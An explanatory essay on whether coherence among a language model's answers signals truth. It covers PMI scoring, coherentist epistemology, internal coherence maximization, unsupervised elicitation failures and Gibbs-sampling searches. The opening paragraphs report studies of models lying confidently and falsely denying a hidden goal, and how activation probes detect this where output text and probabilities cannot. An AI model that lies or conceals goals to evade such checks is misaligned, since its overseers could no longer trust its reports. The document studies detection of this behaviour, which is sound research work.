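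Lies are harder to detect from a model's output probabilities when the model states them confidently. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), the AUC of a detector that used only the output probabilities of a small Google model fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model stated its false answers more confidently. The AUC of a detector that read the model's internal activations stayed near 0.95. These results come from one model and one way of prompting it to lie.

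Some lies cannot be detected from the visible text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that denied the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A newer probe used the models' activations to tell them apart with an AUC of 0.995. A separate prior based only on the denials would have to give both models the same score.

### Choosing between the methods

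A low PMI is better suited to selecting answers for closer inspection than to deciding whether they contradict each other. It can be computed for many answers without anyone listing the relations between them, but it is only a number. A model judge can explain why two answers conflict, and would readily classify the mayonnaise and ketchup answers as compatible. A solver can prove a conflict if someone supplies the rules. Checking low-scoring answers with a judge or solver would reduce false alarms, but it would not recover contradictions that the score had missed.

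None of the methods in the table detects false answers that agree with each other in every question asked.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence score with PMI | A prior that reveals token probabilities, rival answers, and consistent sets for the threshold | Combinations that the prior finds surprising, including links nobody wrote down | Conflicts the prior doesn't recognise, and lies that follow a pattern |
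| Solver check | Logical rules and an accurate translation of each answer | Any logical conflict among the translated answers, however many it involves | Conflicts that no rule covers, and some hidden by "unknown" |
| Probability check | Numerical estimates for events with known logical relations | Estimates that no single distribution could produce, and the size of the error | Conflicts between answers that have no probabilities |
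| Model judge | A capable model that reads the answers side by side, and checks on its bias | Incompatible claims or advice in ordinary language | Conflicts the judge overlooks or is biased towards accepting |
| Self-consistency voting | Several samples for each question | Answers that differ from the majority answer to the same question | Conflicts between answers to different questions |

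## Are answers that fit together more likely to be true?

Answers that fit together are more likely to be true only if something besides their fit connects them to the facts. For a language model, that connection usually comes from its training data. Searches for mutually supporting answers have recovered correct labels that nobody gave the model, but they have also found answers that shared only a political leaning or a writing style.

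### Witnesses who agree

Coherentist philosophers hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes C. I. Lewis's comparison with a court, where several witnesses who agree can settle a case that none could settle alone. In the article's example, John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the kind of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum the next day. Each of these claims makes the others more probable, though none implies another.

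There are two standard objections to the idea that beliefs that fit together are more likely to be true. One is that fit is a relation among beliefs, so it's unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside them. The other is that for any coherent system of beliefs there may be an equally coherent system that contradicts it. Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as beliefs about what a person has just seen. On many versions of this view, coherence strengthens beliefs that already have some support but can't justify beliefs that have none.

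In 1999 the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring coherence by dividing the joint probability of several claims by the product of their separate probabilities:

C = P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ))

The logarithm of C is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). C is 1,000 for the two answers about lupin flour and about 1/105 for the answers that choose mayonnaise for the burger and ketchup for the fries.

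Claims with a high C can still be improbable. The lupin answers, for example, are true together for one person in a thousand. Two unrelated claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a C of only 1, but both are true 81% of the time. *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive* (Olsson, 2001) explains that Shogenji accepted that more coherent beliefs need not be more likely to be true, but argued that the usual notion of "truth conduciveness" was inadequate. If two sets of claims have the same individual probabilities, the set with the higher C is by definition more likely to be true, but this doesn't determine how far to believe the claims after witnesses have made them.

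### Why no measure can guarantee truth

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argue that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of witness reports is more likely to be true. They assume that the witnesses are equally reliable and independent, so that each report depends only on whether its own claim is true. They compare sets of claims that have the same prior probability of all being true. They also assume that a set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of its claims.

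The following example uses their assumptions. Each set contains three equally probable claims, and each claim comes from a different witness. In Set A, there is a 10% chance that all three claims are true, and otherwise exactly one is. In Set B, there is a 10% chance that all three are true, a 20% chance that exactly two are, and a 70% chance that none is. Once the witnesses have spoken, the probability that all three claims are true is

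a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here aₖ is the prior probability that exactly k of the claims are false, and x is the probability that a witness asserts a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that they assert it if it is true.

| How much likelier a witness is to assert a true claim | Set A all true | Set B all true |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times (x = 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Twice (x = 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
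| No likelier (x = 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Good witnesses rarely make more than one mistake. A single mistake can explain the reports in Set B but not those in Set A, so Set A is more likely to be true when the witnesses are good. Poor witnesses often make several mistakes, and Set B is then more likely to be true. A measure that depends only on the claims ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. PMI ranks Set B higher, at +2.98 bits against +0.64 for Set A, so it is wrong when the witnesses are good.

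Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* gives a proof that is logically unrelated to theirs. In his model, nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are. Suppose each of two witnesses has a 30% chance of being fully reliable and otherwise asserts the claim at random, with a probability equal to the claim's prior. If both make the same claim, its probability rises to 0.95 when the prior was 0.01, to 0.72 when it was 0.3, and to 0.95 when it was 0.9. Agreement on an unlikely claim is hard to explain as chance, so it suggests that the witnesses are reliable. Agreement on a likely claim adds little, but the claim was already probable. Shogenji's measure falls across the three cases, from 100 to 3.3 to 1.1, so it can't match a probability that falls and then rises.

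Meijs and Douven (2007) reply that a defender of coherence can question the assumptions behind these proofs. For example, a measure that took the witnesses' reliability into account could rank the sets correctly in every row of the table. Philosophers usually conclude from cases like the last row that each report must be some evidence by itself before agreement can add anything, but Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) disputes this. A guarantee is also a demanding standard, since a measure could be right most of the time without meeting it.

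The proofs therefore don't rule out coherence as fallible evidence of truth. But a language model's answers are not much like the reports of independent witnesses, because they all come from the same weights and training data. One error in the data can skew many answers in the same direction, and asking more questions won't remove it.

### Finding labels without being told the answers

Internal coherence maximization, the labelling method that Wen and colleagues developed, is the best evidence that fit can lead to truth. It gives each set of labels the score

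score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Simple rules define the contradictions. For example, two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be correct. The weight α is usually 50, so a contradiction counts for little compared with a change in mutual predictability. This may be why the search also repairs contradictions directly.

The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes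 early helps the search recover from poor initial labels.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels they had found and compared them with models trained on other labels:

| Task | Labels found by the search | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
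| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two replies, the search's labels gave 68.0% and labels from individual human annotators gave 65.5%.

The five people who tried the blog task were right about 60% of the time. Their labels never contradicted each other, so consistency alone did little to improve their accuracy. The model did better because it had learned more in training about how men and women write.

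Wen and colleagues found their results "too good to be true" and repeated the experiment with a copy of the data that contained no labels. One of them also replicated it with a different model and different code. In another test, Llama models did better when their prompts contained labels from the search than when they contained equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that the search's labels more closely match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the search's mistakes also fit with its correct labels, and a low coherence score would not reveal them.

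In a larger test, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 on those labels. On average, it matched a version trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Claude model trained to rate replies, and a reply it rates highly may not be true.

The method still needs the rule against contradictions. Without it, the method almost always gave every item on Alpaca the same label. It also can't find a pattern unrelated to what the model has learned, such as an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, even though labels that fit that preference are perfectly consistent.

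### When another pattern stands out more

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when the data contain a more noticeable pattern than truth. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a similar method that takes less compute, in which the model labels some examples, is given those labels in its prompt, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy. The researchers also tested several probes, including Burns and colleagues' probe, which looks for coherent beliefs in a model's activations.

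In one test, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them at random. Mentioning the character lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two.

The clearest failure involved political statements from a fact-checking site. The statements were labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two kinds of label were unrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were true, almost every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Such answers can fit together very well, because knowing the leaning of some statements makes it easier to predict the answer for the next.

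Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods with training sets in which all or nearly all examples deserved the same label. The task was to rank malicious computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones, and 99% or 100% of the training commands were safe. No method that used these sets scored above 0.75 AUC. A probe trained instead on an unrelated task with known answers, judging which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

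The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, for which there is no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A method that looks for answers that fit together can therefore be confident even when no answer is correct. The mixture was artificial, and some methods simply learned to tell the two kinds of text apart, but real data also contain questions that a model can't answer.

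### Searching for a coherent set of answers

Qiu and colleagues search for answers with a high coherence score by Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The program starts with any answer set, picks one context at random, and draws a new answer to it in view of all the others. It then repeats this many times. In the long run, it visits each answer set in proportion to

2^(βχ)

where χ is the coherence score and β controls how strongly the search favours high scores.

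Suppose the program uses the earlier prior with ε = 0.001 and starts with mustard on the burger and ketchup for the fries. If it picks the burger, then given ketchup for the fries, mustard and "other" are each 49.9% likely and mayonnaise is 0.3% likely. The program usually moves among the pairs without mayonnaise, and takes about 700 steps on average to reach mayonnaise on both. It then tends to stay there for a long time, because each mayonnaise answer makes the other almost certain.

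With β = 1, the program spends 30% of its time on mayonnaise for both foods, which is the pair's probability under the prior. Raising β to 4 increases that share to 69%, but the average number of steps before the program first reaches the pair grows to more than three billion. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, use a moderate β, and don't claim that the search always finds the highest-scoring set quickly.

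They also describe debate between two copies of a model as Gibbs sampling with two contexts, the case for a claim and the case against it. This is correct if the debaters take turns. But in the paper's pseudocode, both reply at once to the other's previous argument, so in the long run the two arguments in a round become independent of each other. In the sauce example with β = 1, simultaneous updates would produce the clashing pair 10.5% of the time instead of 0.1%. Even when the debaters take turns, the process finds a pair of arguments that answer each other well, which doesn't show which side is right.

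### The arithmetic test

Qiu and colleagues tested the search on GSM8K with a Llama model that has only one billion parameters. Each run used 100 questions and lasted 40 rounds. In the most successful version, the program kept a random quarter of the current answers in the prompt and had the model answer the other questions again. They ran this 100 times and later repeated the experiment with 200 additional questions that never entered the search:

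| Accuracy | Start | After 40 rounds | Average of each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, questions in the search | 24.9% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| Repeat, questions in the search | 23.3% | 44.9% | 56.2% |
| Repeat, questions outside the search | 30.5% | 38.1% | 46.6% |

In the three other versions, accuracy on the outside questions rose from about 30% to 40%. This is the most useful result because it shows that the gain carried over to new questions. The figures in the last column are too optimistic. Somebody who didn't know the correct answers couldn't tell which round was best, and picking the highest of 40 fluctuating results raises the average even if nothing improves. In the repeat, average accuracy on the questions in the search didn't exceed 45.7% in any round.

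The gain may also have a simpler explanation than coherence. Meta, the model's developer, reports that it scores 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, so it could already solve many of the problems it missed at the start. Worked examples in the prompt may have helped it use this ability, whether or not the examples supported each other. A control that kept the model's original answers in the prompt for all 40 rounds would help separate the two explanations.

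In early trials, the search sometimes collapsed onto a narrow group of answers, which Qiu and colleagues suspect had high coherence but low accuracy. To prevent this, they drew half of the new answers from the model's original distribution, without the current answers in the prompt. The accuracy gains therefore came from a search designed not to optimize for coherence alone.

### Which model should supply the prior?

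Qiu and colleagues compared base, chat and reasoning models from the Qwen3 family as priors. They used each prior to score eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. They then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies.

Small priors of all three kinds gave similar results. As the priors grew, the match with the rankings improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy, and that training on problems with checkable answers partly restores it.

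The evidence for this is thin. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. LMArena votes also reflect people's preferences about style as well as truth. The result is a reason to try base models first, and it fits with Wen and colleagues' use of them.

### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence can improve accuracy when a developer also has some correct answers. The developer knows the answers to N questions drawn at random and picks the answer set that does best on a combination of accuracy on those questions and coherence on all of them. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on the whole set of questions is at least

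1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

G is −2χ + log₂ e, where χ is the coherence score of the set of answers that are all correct. The guarantee is strong if the truth takes few bits to describe under the prior.

Suppose the correct answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions take 100 bits in total to encode under the prior. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only 36%, which is worse than guessing. Even the 100-bit total requires the prior to give each correct answer an average probability of about 99.3%, given the earlier ones. If the prior contained no information about the answers and each took one bit, the developer would need more than four known answers per question before the guarantee rose above zero. The theorem shows how the prior and the known answers combine, but it can't explain the size of the gains in the experiments.

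The theorem also assumes that the prior's probabilities don't depend on the order of the questions, which holds only approximately for language models. And it doesn't cover the experiments, where the search uses coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's pretraining text takes the place of the known answers. They give a rough argument for this, and the revised version of the paper lists what a proof would still need.

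Qiu and colleagues narrowed two other claims in that revision. They originally called coherence the optimal way to penalise complicated answer sets. They now say that, among penalties based on description length, a prior as close as possible to the source of the correct answers gives the best worst-case lower bound on accuracy. A method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than its rivals in practice, and they say that no experiment has yet compared them. They also originally described debate, repeated self-training and internal coherence maximization as special cases of their method. Now only debate is an exact case, and the other two are an approximation and a closely related method.

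### Too much coherence

A long search can raise the coherence score by changing features of the answers that are unrelated to truth. In the run where Claude 3.5 Haiku's science answers became emotional, the four answers that were emotional from the start barely changed. The similarity between those four and the other answers kept rising, while the similarity within each group levelled off. The larger group took on the style of the smaller one, so the search doesn't simply follow the majority.

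Qiu and colleagues suggest two general causes of such over-optimization. The first is that the prior may differ slightly from what the developer wants. They expect this to reduce accuracy only a little, but a search that exploits the difference could badly distort a property such as readability. The second is asking too many questions on a narrow topic about which the prior contains little information, which can reduce accuracy by any amount.

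They recommend stopping early, using fewer questions or lowering β. But to choose the right setting, a developer has to measure accuracy or readability during the search. That requires some correct answers or human ratings, which the method is meant to do without.

### Can a conspiracy theory be coherent?

An old objection about rival systems of belief is that a conspiracy theory can be as coherent as the truth. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories contradict the text the prior was trained on, so they start with a low score.

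Some evidence suggests that answers that fit together are more likely to be true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, internal coherence maximization still gave results close to those from correct labels. When Wen and colleagues started the search with wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of the early mistakes. This evidence is weaker for falsehoods that are common in the training text, and it doesn't address cases where the search settles on a pattern other than truth, such as political leaning.

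Qiu and colleagues state a condition for success, which is that the true answer set must score higher than a typical set drawn from the prior. This condition is too weak. Suppose that, on some topic, 40% of the speakers in the prior are well informed and answer each question correctly with a probability of 0.95. The other 60% believe a popular myth and answer falsely with the same probability. For four questions, the scores are:

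| Answer set | χ |
|---|---|
| All true | −1.62 |
| Average set drawn from the prior | −2.10 |
| All false | −1.03 |

The truth scores higher than the average, as the condition requires, but a search for the highest score would return the myth. A search that uses coherence alone finds the truth only if the truth scores higher than every coherent falsehood, and nobody can check this without knowing the truth.

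A few known answers can change which answers are most coherent. If the developer knows the true answers to two of the four questions and fixes them, the probability that the speaker is well informed rises from 40% to 99.6%, and the true answers to the other two questions become the most coherent choice. The known answers play the same role as the coherentists' beliefs close to experience. They help because the myth's believers get those two questions wrong. Known answers about geography would not help if believers and well-informed speakers answered such questions equally well.

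Qiu and colleagues also argue that false ideologies eventually clash with new observations. Their example is the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral principle, not an observation. Someone who accepts both has to give one up to be coherent, and a defender of slavery could have chosen to reject universal rights.
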